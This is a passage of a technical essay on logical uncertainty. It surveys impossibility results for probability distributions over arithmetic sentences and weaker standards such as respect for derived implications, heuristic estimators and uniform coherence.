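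Some coherent distributions are approximable. Mercier and colleagues obtain one from Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that PA can define complete consistent extensions of itself. The construction works like a program that goes through a fixed list of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃, … each day. It accepts each sentence unless it has already found a proof that the sentence contradicts PA together with the choices earlier on the list, in which case it accepts the negation. The decision about A₁ changes at most once. After that, the decision about A₂ changes at most once more, and so on, so every decision eventually settles. The sentences accepted in the end form a complete consistent extension of PA, and assigning them probability 1 and all others 0 gives a coherent distribution.

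Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but D3, the sentence "this digit is a 3", comes first on the list. The program gives D3 probability 1 until it finds a refutation, and 0 from then on. Until then, D3 looks the same in the output as a sentence that will keep probability 1 forever.

Conditioning cannot change a distribution that gives only probabilities 0 and 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore also take weighted averages of several such distributions, each based on different assumptions about observable events. These averages are still approximable, and so are their conditional probabilities, because they are ratios of approximable numbers.

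No one knows at any stage how close a guess is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually have some idea of how fast their estimates converge. Mercier and colleagues conclude that, for finite reasoners, a distribution that is only approximable is as useless as one that arithmetic cannot define. This seems too pessimistic. That judgement is fair for a distribution known only through its limit, but one can also require the guesses to be reasonable before they converge.

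### Gaifman's condition

Coherence with PA is a weak constraint on claims about all numbers. Haim Gaifman proposed a stronger one in 1964: a universal claim should be as probable as the limit of its finite conjunctions of instances. For every formula F(x),

P(for all x, F(x)) = lim P(F(0) ∧ F(1) ∧ … ∧ F(n)) as n → ∞.

Coherence gives only half of this, namely that the left side is at most the right side.

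The main argument for the condition is that learning from examples depends on it. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, consider a reasoner who conditions on more and more instances of a universal claim. Since the claim implies all its instances, its probability given the first n + 1 of them is

P(for all x, F(x)) / P(F(0) ∧ … ∧ F(n)).

Suppose the claim that F holds for every number starts with probability 0.2. After the reasoner sees some instances, the claim's probability is the ratio of 0.2 to the probability of their conjunction. If the probabilities of the conjunctions fall towards 0.2, this ratio approaches 1 and the reasoner becomes convinced. If they level off at 0.5, the ratio never exceeds 0.4, however many instances the reasoner sees. The difference of 0.3 is the probability assigned to models in which F holds for every ordinary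 number but fails for some number larger than all of them. The ratio therefore approaches 1 exactly when the claim satisfies Gaifman's condition and starts with positive probability.

The procrastinating agent's beliefs can violate the condition. If they satisfied it, an agent that was certain, for each moment, that it does not press the button then would also be certain that it never presses the button.

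The condition also conflicts with the strictest form of non-dogmatism, which allows probability 1 only for theorems. For example, PA proves each instance of the claim that PA is consistent, but not the claim itself, so Gaifman's condition requires certainty of a sentence that is not a theorem. Hutter and colleagues describe the general conflict and settle for a weaker form of non-dogmatism, which requires positive probability only for sentences that are true in some separating model. In a separating model, any two different functions differ on an argument that the language can name. For the natural numbers, this excludes models with extra numbers that no numeral stands for.

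To construct a distribution with both properties, they list all sentences that have a separating model, choose such a model for each, and give the ith model weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Every sentence on the list therefore has positive probability. This proves that such a distribution exists but does not provide a way to compute it, because no program can determine which sentences belong on the list.

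### Certainty about arithmetic and Tarski's theorem

Gaifman's condition has a drastic consequence for arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues show that if P is coherent with PA and satisfies the condition for every formula, it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. (Their statement of the theorem has a product where additivity needs a sum, but this doesn't affect the proof.) The argument adds one quantifier at a time:

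1. PA proves or refutes every sentence that a finite calculation can check, so these sentences have the right probabilities.
2. Suppose "for all x, F(x)" is true and its instances have the right probabilities. Then every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the universal claim.
3. If the universal claim is false, some instance has probability 0. The claim implies that instance, so by coherence it also has probability 0.
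4. "There is an x such that F(x)" is the negation of a universal claim, so it has the right probability too.

The sentences of arithmetic with P(A) = 1 are therefore exactly the true ones. If a formula of arithmetic defined P, another formula would define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So P is not definable in arithmetic, and therefore not approximable.

Gaifman and Snir's framework starts from these certainties because all its possible worlds share the ordinary natural numbers. Mercier and colleagues point out that dropping Gaifman's condition from the framework does not avoid the problem, because the shared numbers already imply the condition. In each of these worlds, an existential claim is true only if one of its instances is, so by the laws of probability, the claim's probability is the limit of the probabilities of finite disjunctions of its instances.

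Gaifman and Snir knew that their distributions are not definable in the ordinary sense. They therefore call a distribution definable if its values on elementary empirical sentences, such as "tosses 3 and 8 both landed heads", are definable. This is reasonable for some purposes, since these values determine all the others. For independent tosses of a fair coin, the elementary values are easy to calculate.

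Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language. They start from Hilary Putnam's two requirements, that the language of an inductive logic should be rich enough for science and that its probabilities should be in some sense accessible, ideally computable. Gaifman and Snir's definition requires accessible probabilities only for sentences without any real mathematics.

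### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

One could try to avoid Tarski's theorem by applying Gaifman's condition only to Π1 sentences, which have the form "every number passes a certain mechanical check." Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. PA proves each instance of a true Π1 sentence, so the restricted condition requires certainty of all true Π1 sentences. A Π2 sentence has one more quantifier, with the form "for every x there is a y such that the pair passes a certain mechanical check."

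MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives the abstract for a result that Will Sawin and Abram Demski obtained at a workshop in July 2013. According to the abstract, if a computable series of probabilities converges to 1 on true Π1 sentences and has some plausible coherence properties, it converges to arbitrarily low probabilities on some short, true Π2 sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as a conflict between four requirements: approximability, non-dogmatism, Gaifman's condition for Π1 sentences, and a very weak form of coherence.

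Non-dogmatism is best understood here as the requirement that no true sentence gets probability 0. Its strictest form conflicts with Gaifman's condition whether or not P is approximable, as the example of PA's consistency shows.

The diagonal lemma gives a short proof. Let Pₙ(A) be the program's nth guess for A, and let S be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the following:

For every k ≥ 1 there is an n > k such that Pₙ(S) < 1/k.

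S is a Π2 sentence. Suppose it is false. Then for some k, every guess for S after the kth is at least 1/k. That is a true Π1 sentence, so P assigns it probability 1. It contradicts S, so P(S) = 0. But guesses that stay at or above 1/k cannot converge to 0, so S must be true. Then for every k, some guess after the kth is below 1/k. Since the guesses converge, their limit must be 0, so P assigns probability 0 to a true sentence.

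This argument uses only one rule of coherence, which is that if P is certain of A, and A provably contradicts B, then P(B) = 0. A reasoner who follows this rule and becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence must either fail to converge or be certain that some true sentence is false.

Even if we accept this kind of dogmatism, approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman's condition are incompatible, as Garrabrant and colleagues note. A variant of the argument about Z proves this. Call a day "settled" for a sentence if no later guess differs from that day's guess by more than 1/8. That a day is settled is a Π1 claim, so P assigns it probability 1 if it is true. Let Z′ be the sentence that the guess for Z′ on its first settled day is below 1/2. PA can prove that the earlier days are not settled, so P assigns probability 1 to the correct first settled day, and hence to either Z′ or ¬Z′.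 If the guess on that day is below 1/2, P(Z′) is 1, but the later guesses never exceed 5/8. Otherwise, P(Z′) is 0, but the later guesses never fall below 3/8.

The results for distributions coherent with PA fit together as follows:

| Additional requirement | Computable? | Approximable in the limit? | Arithmetically definable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None are | Some are | Some are |
| Certainty of every true Π1 sentence | None are | None are | Some are |
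| Gaifman's condition for every formula | None are | None are | None are |

The definable distributions in the second row come from applying Feferman's construction to PA together with all true Π1 sentences. A formula can define that set of axioms even though no program can list it.

The distribution of Hutter and colleagues satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives positive probability to every true sentence of arithmetic. By the theorem, it therefore can't be approximable, meaning that no program can produce guesses that converge to the right value for every sentence. Hutter and colleagues end with some ideas about how an autonomous agent might approximate their theory. The theorem leaves open whether an agent could do this for a limited class of sentences, but no agent could do it for all sentences at once.

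### Conditioning on any theory

Another impossibility result does not depend on computation at all. In *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, considers a function that gives a probability P(A given T) for every sentence A and every consistent theory T, including theories with infinitely many axioms. He assumes three laws:

1. If T proves that exactly one sentence on a list is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1.
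2. P(A ∧ R given T) = P(R given T) × P(A given T and R).
3. Adding sentences that A implies to a theory never lowers the probability of A.

He also wants P(A given T) to be 1 only if T proves A. The theorem is that no function meets all these requirements.

The proof builds a theory that makes A less and less likely without ever refuting it. We start with a theory that does not settle A, and suppose A has probability 1/2. We then choose a sentence R that the theory together with A neither proves nor refutes. Either A ∧ R or A ∧ ¬R has at most half of A's probability. If it is A ∧ R, we add the axiom A → R, which rules out A ∧ ¬R. Otherwise we add A → ¬R, which rules out A ∧ R. Either axiom removes at least half of A's probability but none of the probability of ¬A. The odds of A were 1 to 1 and are now at most 1 to 2. After ten such steps they are at most 1 to 1,024.

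The axioms added over infinitely many steps together form one theory. ¬A implies every added axiom, so by the third law, the probability of ¬A given the whole theory is at least as high as at any finite step, and must therefore be 1. But the theory doesn't prove ¬A, because each new axiom was consistent with A and everything before it.

For a finite set of added axioms, the third law follows from the other two. Garrabrant left open whether the theorem still holds without the third law when the set is infinite.

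Three points make the result less troubling. One reader of Garrabrant's post observed that the final theory amounts to infinite evidence against A, so certainty is not surprising. Another doubted that a good reasoner needs to be able to condition on arbitrary infinite theories, including ones that no program can list. The construction also chooses each axiom based on the reasoner's own probabilities, so nobody is likely to come across such a theory by accident. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses a related method, choosing which theorems to show a reasoner to push a probability up or down.

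### Which requirement to give up

Garrabrant and colleagues give up Gaifman's condition. They argue that a method for refining beliefs cannot be practical unless a program can carry it out, and they also want coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism. Hutter and colleagues prioritize learning from examples. They keep Gaifman's condition and positive starting probabilities, which together are necessary and sufficient for confirming every universal claim that holds in a separating model, and give up approximability. Gaifman and Snir keep certainty about arithmetic because their subject is empirical uncertainty, and they require definable probabilities only in that domain.

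Mercier and colleagues also abandon Gaifman's condition and the assumption that all possible worlds share the ordinary numbers. Since this yields only approximable distributions, they consider giving up logical omniscience too. One suggestion is to allow inconsistent possible worlds. Another is to replace certainty of all theorems with the requirement that P(B given A and A → B) = 1, so that a reasoner who has learned both premises can draw the conclusion. Any propositionally coherent distribution already meets this requirement whenever the premises have positive joint probability, but the requirement doesn't specify how confident a reasoner should be in a theorem before finding a proof.

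For a reasoner who is uncertain about arithmetic, Gaifman's condition seems the right one to give up. The full condition removes all of that uncertainty, and even the version for Π1 sentences requires certainty that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Without the condition, some true universal claims may never reach probability 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, a reasoner could verify one even number after another while its confidence levelled off at 0.97. This is a failure of induction, but it seems tolerable, since at any given time the reasoner has checked only finitely many cases and has good reason to leave some room for doubt.

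## Respecting the derivations one has found

No program can compute probabilities that respect every theorem, but a reasoner's probabilities can still respect the theorems it has proved. Requiring only this is the oldest way to weaken coherence. I. J. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) let probabilities change through thought alone and required only that they fit the logical relations found so far. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms for subjective probability had become standard, raised the difficulty against his own theory. The theory would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the bet could win.

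Good's requirement keeps the first and third derivation principles, but only for derivations the reasoner has already found. A sentence the reasoner has proved gets probability one, and if the reasoner has derived B from A, then P(A) ≤ P(B). The usual justification for even this limited requirement is an argument about bets.

### Which outcomes are possible?

Take two open questions in number theory. A is the claim that there are infinitely many Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7 and 31. B is the claim that there are infinitely many perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Euclid showed that if 2^p − 1 is prime, then 2^(p−1)(2^p − 1) is perfect, so A implies B. Suppose someone who has never seen Euclid's argument gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.6.

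As in the earlier Dutch books, these probabilities serve as prices for tickets that pay $1. A bookie sells the person a ticket on A for 80 cents and buys a ticket on B from them for 60 cents, which leaves the person 20 cents down. The final result depends on which claims are true:

| Outcome | Person collects on A | Person pays on B | Person's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | $1 | $1 | −$0.20 |
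| Only B true | $0 | $1 | −$1.20 |
| Neither true | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 |
| Only A true | $1 | $0 | +$0.80 |

Euclid's argument rules out the last outcome, so the person is certain to lose at least 20 cents. If that outcome were possible, the bets would not guarantee a loss.

The general result is due to de Finetti. Each possible outcome can be written as a row of ones and zeros, with one entry for each sentence. Prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they are a weighted average of the rows. If they are, the person's gains and losses average to zero under the same weights, so the person cannot lose in every row. If they are not, some plane separates the prices from all the rows, and its coefficients give the number of tickets the bookie should trade on each sentence. The prices 0.8 and 0.6 are an average of the four rows above, with weight 0.6 on "both true", 0.2 on "only A true" and 0.2 on "neither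 true". Without the row "only A true", every average gives A at most the probability of B.

The argument therefore depends on which outcomes count as possible. The usual view counts whatever is logically possible. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed using what is "personally possible" instead, where a sentence is personally possible for someone unless they know that it is false. His axioms require probability one only for sentences whose negation is not personally possible, and require P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) only if "A and B" is not personally possible. He also uses "know" in a strict sense, so that someone can know A and know that A implies B without knowing B, because they have never put the two together.

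He changes the rules for the bookie to match, so that the bookie may know no more than the person does. A bookie would have to have read Euclid to tell that the bets above guarantee a profit, and such a bookie is not a fair opponent. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), objects that this standard is too weak. If a person has not noticed that their probabilities are incoherent, a bookie with the same knowledge has not noticed either, so only people who know that they are incoherent violate the standard.

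The objection seems right, but a stronger version of the idea avoids it. In this version, the reasoner's derivations determine which rows remain, and the bookie may do as much calculation with the prices as the bets require. Someone who has read Euclid and still gives A 0.8 and B 0.6 then violates the standard, even if they have not compared the two numbers. "Respect for derived implications" will refer to this version.

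### Giving entailments their own probabilities

A reasoner may also have opinions about derivations it has not found, such as thinking that A probably implies B before seeing a proof. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), represents such opinions by adding "A entails B" to the language as an atomic sentence, which a truth table treats as a single letter.

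Garber was responding to a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation with an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If e is the irregularity and h the theory, P(e) was already 1, so conditioning on e could not raise P(h). Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that h entails e, which a logically omniscient reasoner would have known from the start.

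Garber rejects the idea of one ideal language in which science does all its reasoning. He compares probability theory to a hand-held calculator, into which one enters only the sentences that matter for the problem. The possible outcomes are then all the ways of assigning true or false to those sentences, so avoiding a sure loss does not force "A entails B" to have probability 0 or 1. To give the new letter some of its meaning, he requires that

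P(A ∧ B ∧ "A entails B") = P(A ∧ "A entails B").

This gives no probability to outcomes in which A is true and entails B but B is false.

Garber proves that a reasoner can meet this condition and remain uncertain of almost every entailment. For most sentences, the proof gives "A entails B" the same probabilities as ¬A, so A and "A entails B" are never true together and both sides of the equation are zero. This also shows how weak the condition is, since ¬A is not a kind of entailment. Garber says that the condition does not guarantee that "A entails B" stands for a kind of entailment.

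In his numerical example, P(e) = 1, P(h) = 0.4, P("h entails e") = 0.4, and the probability that h is true and entails e is 0.3. When the reasoner learns the entailment, P(h) rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Eells points out that this proves only that the discovery can raise confidence in h, not that it always should. He repeats an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a theory of acupuncture turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift. That would count against the theory, because a theory that implies something so remote from its subject probably implies everything and is therefore inconsistent. Howson goes further in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, arguing that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem of old evidence. Even if he is right, a reasoner may still need a probability for "A entails B", which is what matters for logical uncertainty.

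Another objection from Eells, which matters more here, is that Garber's standard is too demanding for some logical truths and too lenient for others. Garber's reasoner must be certain of every truth-table tautology in its language, including some too long for anyone to read. But it may give any probability to "everything that is F is F", which counts as a single letter because it begins with a quantifier. A richer logic would not help, because any logic has some enormously complex truths and leaves out some very simple ones.

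Eells concludes that either a reasoner should have to recognise simple logical facts but not complicated ones, or rationality should come in degrees. He does not offer a measure of complexity, and it is hard to see what the right one would be. The length of the shortest proof is an obvious candidate, but short proofs can be very hard to find. For example, one can prove that a 600-digit number has a divisor in a certain range by giving the divisor and doing one division, but finding that divisor may be beyond any computer.

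### A limited stock of sentences, and degrees of incoherence

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman proposed requiring coherence only over a limited set of sentences, which can change with the context. If the set is finite, the impossibility results for computable distributions no longer apply, because some finite table of probabilities is coherent over the set and a program can store it. But it is hard to know which table to store, because the right one may depend on proofs that nobody has found.

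One could instead limit the stock by logical form, leaving it infinite. Mercier and colleagues consider this for Gaifman and Snir's probabilities, which equal 1 for every arithmetical truth. To be computable, these would have to be restricted to sentences whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds, such as "some number below 1,000 divides N". A finite calculation can check any such sentence. Mercier and colleagues dismiss the restriction as draconian because it gives up most of the mathematics the language was meant to express.

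Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane keep full coherence as the ideal and measure how far a person falls short of it by the largest loss a bookie can guarantee, relative to the size of the bets. Of the several ways to define that size, the simplest for an example is to add up what the tickets could pay. The person who gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.6 loses at least 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so their degree of incoherence is 0.1.

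Such a measure can separate small errors from large ones, but it is a poor guide to how reasonable someone is. The person who gave each possible digit of π probability 0.1 was sure to lose 90 cents on a one-dollar ticket, so their degree of incoherence is 0.9. Someone who gives the true digit a probability of 0.9 for no reason, and divides the rest equally among the other digits, has a degree of only 0.1. The first person's answer was still more sensible, since the second person was just lucky. The measure shows how far a reasoner is from omniscience, and a reasoner cannot compute its own score without the derivations it lacks.

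### Three sentences and two steps

A third sentence shows how the standards differ. Let C be the claim that, for infinitely many numbers n, the reciprocals of n's divisors add up to a whole number. For 6, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 2. B implies C because the divisors of a perfect number n, including n itself, add up to 2n. Dividing each divisor by n gives the reciprocals of the divisors, so the reciprocals add up to 2.

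Suppose a reasoner's probabilities for A, B and C are a, b and c, which start at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The reasoner then finds Euclid's argument, and later the argument from B to C. Assume that T proves nothing else about how the sentences are related, and neither proves nor disproves any of them.

| Standard | Before either step | After deriving A → B | After deriving B → C as well |
|---|---|---|---|
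| Coherence with T | a ≤ b ≤ c | a ≤ b ≤ c | a ≤ b ≤ c |
| Respect for derived implications | Any values | a ≤ b | a ≤ b ≤ c |
| Garber's device | Any values, but "A entails B" gets at most 1 − a + b | a ≤ b, with values fixed by conditioning | a ≤ b ≤ c, with values fixed by conditioning |
| Limited stock that grows with each proof | Any values | a ≤ b | a ≤ b ≤ c |
| Degree of incoherence of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

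The degree is 0.25 because a bookie who has both arguments can sell a one-dollar ticket on A for 80 cents and buy one on C for 30 cents, which guarantees a profit of 50 cents on two dollars of tickets.

Garber's device restricts the reasoner even before the first step. "A entails B" rules out A being true without B, which has probability at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the reasoner can give the entailment a probability of at most 0.8. Suppose it gives 0.5, made up of 0.30 for both A and B being true, 0.05 for only B, and 0.15 for neither. When it finds Euclid's argument, it conditions on the entailment and moves to 0.30/0.5 = 0.6 for A and 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 for B.

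Respecting a derived implication doesn't determine the new values. The reasoner could lower A to 0.6, raise B to 0.8 or move both to 0.7. Garber raises this objection to the view, close to Good's, that a reasoner should just become as coherent as it can. His own method gives a definite answer, but only because it assumes the reasoner already had an opinion about how the entailment bears on A and B. Very few people have such opinions about a proof they have not imagined.

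The second step also bears on Hacking's strict notion of knowledge. A reasoner may have derived A → B and B → C without combining them into A → C, and may still give A 0.8 and C 0.3. Hacking would excuse this. But once the reasoner assigns B any probability, it violates one of the two steps, because no number is both at least 0.8 and at most 0.3. A bookie who knows only the separate steps can expose the error by asking for a price on B. Failing to combine derivations is therefore a weak excuse when the intermediate sentences are under discussion.

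### Tractable consistency and respect for proofs

Even with a fixed set of derivations, respecting them can take too long. Fifty sentences have up to 2^50 rows, more than a thousand trillion. Deciding whether given prices are a weighted average of the permitted rows is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Paul Christiano's report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014) addresses this problem by suggesting a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations, according to the abstract MIRI published. The abstract gives the main difficulty as relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences.

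A reasoner that checks its probabilities only on pairs of sentences, using equations such as P(X) = P(X ∧ Y) + P(X ∧ ¬Y), can accept bets that are certain to lose money. Standard methods for linear equations and inequalities can quickly find probabilities that pass this test, as long as the list of sentences is not too long. Suppose X, Y and Z each have probability 1/2, and the reasoner is certain that any two of them have opposite truth values. Each pair passes the test, but three sentences cannot all differ when there are only two truth values. The bookie sells the reasoner three tickets for $1 each, one for each pair, and each ticket pays $1 if the two sentences differ. At most two tickets pay, so the reasoner loses at least $1.

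Christiano returned to the subject with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center. Their *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) concerns a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns an estimate. The arguments need not be proofs, and later arguments can overturn the estimate. Many of them rest on the presumption of independence, which means estimating the average of two quantities' product as the product of their averages unless there is a reason to think the quantities are correlated.

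Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an estimator to respect proofs. If someone has a proof that a quantity is never negative, they should be able to turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. They also want estimates to be linear, so that the estimate of a difference is the difference of the estimates. Together, these properties yield the older rule about implication. Let the value of a sentence be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A proof of A → B shows that the value of B minus the value of A is never negative, so the estimate for B is then at least the estimate for A.

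They found no estimator with all the properties they wanted. Their main open problem is whether one can accept the intuitively good uses of the presumption without also accepting spurious arguments. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), the three of them, with Jacob Hilton and Andrea Lincoln, add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates a quantity as 5, it should, given the same arguments, estimate the difference between the quantity and its own answer as zero. This requirement is related to the second derivation principle because it concerns what the estimator can work out about its own estimates. They also considered requiring its errors to average zero over a whole family of quantities, but found obstacles in two test problems. In 2025 the Center narrowed its aim to estimating a neural network's average output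 from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs for the same computing time.

### Before a derivation is found

The most common objection to all these standards is that they barely constrain a statement's probability until somebody finds a relevant derivation. Let N be a thousand-digit number that nobody has tested. A reasoner may give "N is prime" a probability of 0.99, instead of the usual 1 in 2,300, without violating any derivation about N in particular. A reasoner that never tries to prove anything meets the standards most easily, since it has no derivations to respect.

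One reply is that coherence is equally permissive about ordinary facts. It allows someone to be 99% sure of rain tomorrow for no reason, and we do not expect the laws of probability to forecast the weather. Garber's calculator fits this reply, because its user has to supply the starting probabilities. But coherence with T does fix the probability that N is prime, at either 0 or 1. If we drop that constraint and put nothing in its place, we have no standard that favors a mathematician's estimate of 1 in 2,300 over 0.99, though the mathematician's estimate seems better.

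Derivations can also constrain a reasoner's probabilities more than the objection assumes. A reasoner who knows the prime number theorem knows roughly how many thousand-digit numbers are prime, and that number is the same in every outcome it considers possible. The probabilities it gives to each of these numbers being prime must therefore average about 1/2,300, so they cannot all be 0.99. This condition follows from the theorem before the reasoner has tested any particular number. The reasoner can still give 0.99 to N if its other probabilities are low enough to preserve the average.

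The charge that the standards reward idleness needs a different answer, based on whether calculating is worth the effort. Suppose Savage's gambler can name a digit and wins $10 if it is the 87,653rd digit of π. A guess is worth $1 on average and a reliable calculation is worth $10, so the gambler should calculate if it costs less than $9. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone who updates by conditioning, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Applied to calculation, this suggests that we can criticise a reasoner's decision to skip an easy and useful derivation, even if its present probabilities respect everything it has derived. This reply seems sound, but it assumes that the reasoner has a sensible opinion about what the calculation would show, and the standards leave such opinions open.

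Heuristic estimators address the objection most directly, since they are supposed to give a number when no proof is available. For claim A, the estimate starts from the fact that numbers near 2^p are prime with a frequency of about 1/(p ln 2). If we treat 2^p − 1 as a typical number of its size and assume that different cases are independent, the expected number of Mersenne primes is the sum of 1/(p ln 2) over all primes p. This sum grows without limit, although very slowly, which supports a high probability for A. Since A implies B by Euclid's argument and B implies C, C should be at least as probable as A. The initial 0.3 for C therefore looks too low, even though nobody has proved any of the three claims.

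The estimator has no general rule for which arguments to accept. When the truth values of sentences are connected, the same presumption can give a confident wrong answer until someone finds the connection. Respect for proofs also does not explain what is wrong with a reasoner that gives probability 0.99 to N and to thousands of similar numbers, while lowering its probabilities elsewhere to keep the average right. A bookie who knows no more than the reasoner cannot guarantee a profit on any one of these numbers, but could expect to win almost every time by betting small amounts against a long list of them.

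## Respecting patterns of provable sentences before the proofs arrive

Respecting derivations constrains a reasoner only after it has found them. A stronger requirement is that when a simple rule produces one theorem after another, the reasoner should come to trust the rule's next sentence before it has a proof. A reasoner can fail to do this even if its probabilities eventually become coherent.

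### Why coherence in the limit is too weak

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a program, prg, from numbers to numbers, and the claims prg(7) = 0 and prg(7) = 1. A program has only one output for each input, so T can easily prove that the claims are not both true. A reasoner may still give both of them probability 1 until prg(7) halts, then switch to the correct values. Both probabilities converge to the right limits, so the reasoner can be coherent in the limit.

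This mistake ends when the program halts, but the reasoner can make it again for prg(8), prg(9) and every later input. If prg takes longer and longer to run, there are infinitely many such mistakes on any given day. Requiring certainty, on day n, of every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols does not help, because the reasoner could still assign any probability to a claim until n reaches the length of its proof.

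### Demski's random theories

One distribution that a program can approximate comes from Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). The construction builds a theory at random, starting here with the axioms of T:

1. Draw a sentence at random, using a grammar that makes short sentences more likely.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with T and everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

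P(A) is the probability that the process eventually keeps A. Every sentence comes up again and again, so the process eventually keeps every theorem. It rejects A only if the sentences kept so far refute A, in which case it will keep ¬A the next time ¬A comes up. With probability one, the result is therefore a complete consistent extension of T, which makes P coherent. P also gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with T, because any such sentence might be drawn first. Sam Eisenstat later adapted the idea for his own prior.

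No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's program estimates P(A) by building one random theory after another, stopping each when A or ¬A turns up. After adding each sentence, it looks for a contradiction for one unit of time in the first theory, two units in the second, and so on, and drops the sentence if it finds one. Any contradiction takes only a finite time to find, so undetected ones become rare, and the fraction of theories that contain A converges to P(A).

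If the proof of a theorem is too long to find in the time available, the program treats the theorem like any undecided sentence. Demski considers this an advantage because the probability of a universal claim can then rise as more of its instances turn out to be true. But convergence alone does not guarantee good estimates before the program finds the proofs.

### Uniform coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, a paper they later retitled *Inductive Coherence*, place conditions on the estimates themselves. Let Pₙ(A) be the probability that a program gives A on day n. The program is uniformly coherent if it meets three conditions:

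1. Pₙ(F) tends to 0, where F is a fixed contradiction.
2. If A₁, A₂, … is an efficiently computable sequence and T proves Aₙ → Aₙ₊₁ for every n, then Pₙ(Aₙ) converges.
3. If three efficiently computable sequences are such that, for every n, T proves that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, then Pₙ(Aₙ) + Pₙ(Bₙ) + Pₙ(Cₙ) tends to 1.

A sequence is efficiently computable if a program can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n, however long that member's proof is.

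The most important consequence concerns sequences of theorems. If T proves every Aₙ, then exactly one item in the list Aₙ, F, F is true. By condition 3, the three probabilities add up to nearly 1 for large n, and by condition 1 the two contradictions contribute almost nothing. So Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1. Similar arguments give the other rows of this table, in which all sequences are efficiently computable:

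| What T proves for every n | What happens on day n as n grows |
|---|---|
| Aₙ | Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1 |
| Aₙ ↔ Bₙ | Pₙ(Aₙ) − Pₙ(Bₙ) tends to 0 |
| Aₙ → Bₙ | Pₙ(Aₙ) exceeds Pₙ(Bₙ) by at most an amount that tends to 0 |
| Exactly one of k sentences is true | Their probabilities add up to nearly 1 |
| Aₙ contradicts every earlier member of its sequence | Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 0 |

The last row needs condition 2. Let Aₙ be the claim that the smallest counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has exactly n digits, and let Bₙ be "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ". Each Bₙ implies the next, so Pₙ(Bₙ) converges to some number p. Pₙ(Bₙ₋₁) converges to the same p, because condition 2 also applies to a sequence that alternates between Bₙ and Bₙ₋₁. Exactly one of Bₙ₋₁, Aₙ and ¬Bₙ is true, so their probabilities must sum to 1 in the limit. Since Pₙ(Bₙ₋₁) tends to p and Pₙ(¬Bₙ) tends to 1 − p, Pₙ(Aₙ) must tend to 0.

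Uniform coherence implies coherence in the limit, because repeating a single sentence A forever gives an efficiently computable sequence. Condition 2 then makes the probability of A converge, and conditions 1 and 3 make the limits coherent.

Coherence in the limit does not imply uniform coherence, because the order of the quantifiers differs. For an efficiently computable sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, … and a margin e > 0, coherence in the limit guarantees that each Aₙ has a day after which its probability stays above 1 − e. That day depends on n and may come after the proof of Aₙ. Uniform coherence guarantees a single number N such that Pₙ(Aₙ), the probability of Aₙ on day n, is above 1 − e for every n greater than N. If N is 1,000, the reasoner gives A₁₀₀₁ a probability above 1 − e on day 1,001, even if its proof will take another million years to find.

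The guarantee is not limited to checking the nth sentence on the nth day. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction*, if A₁, A₂, A₃, … is efficiently computable, so is A₁, A₄, A₉, …. Applied to this second sequence, the guarantee makes the reasoner nearly certain of the n²th theorem by day n, once n is large enough. Days count rounds of estimation, not computing time, so the work done on day n may grow exponentially or faster.

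### Two names and an earlier definition

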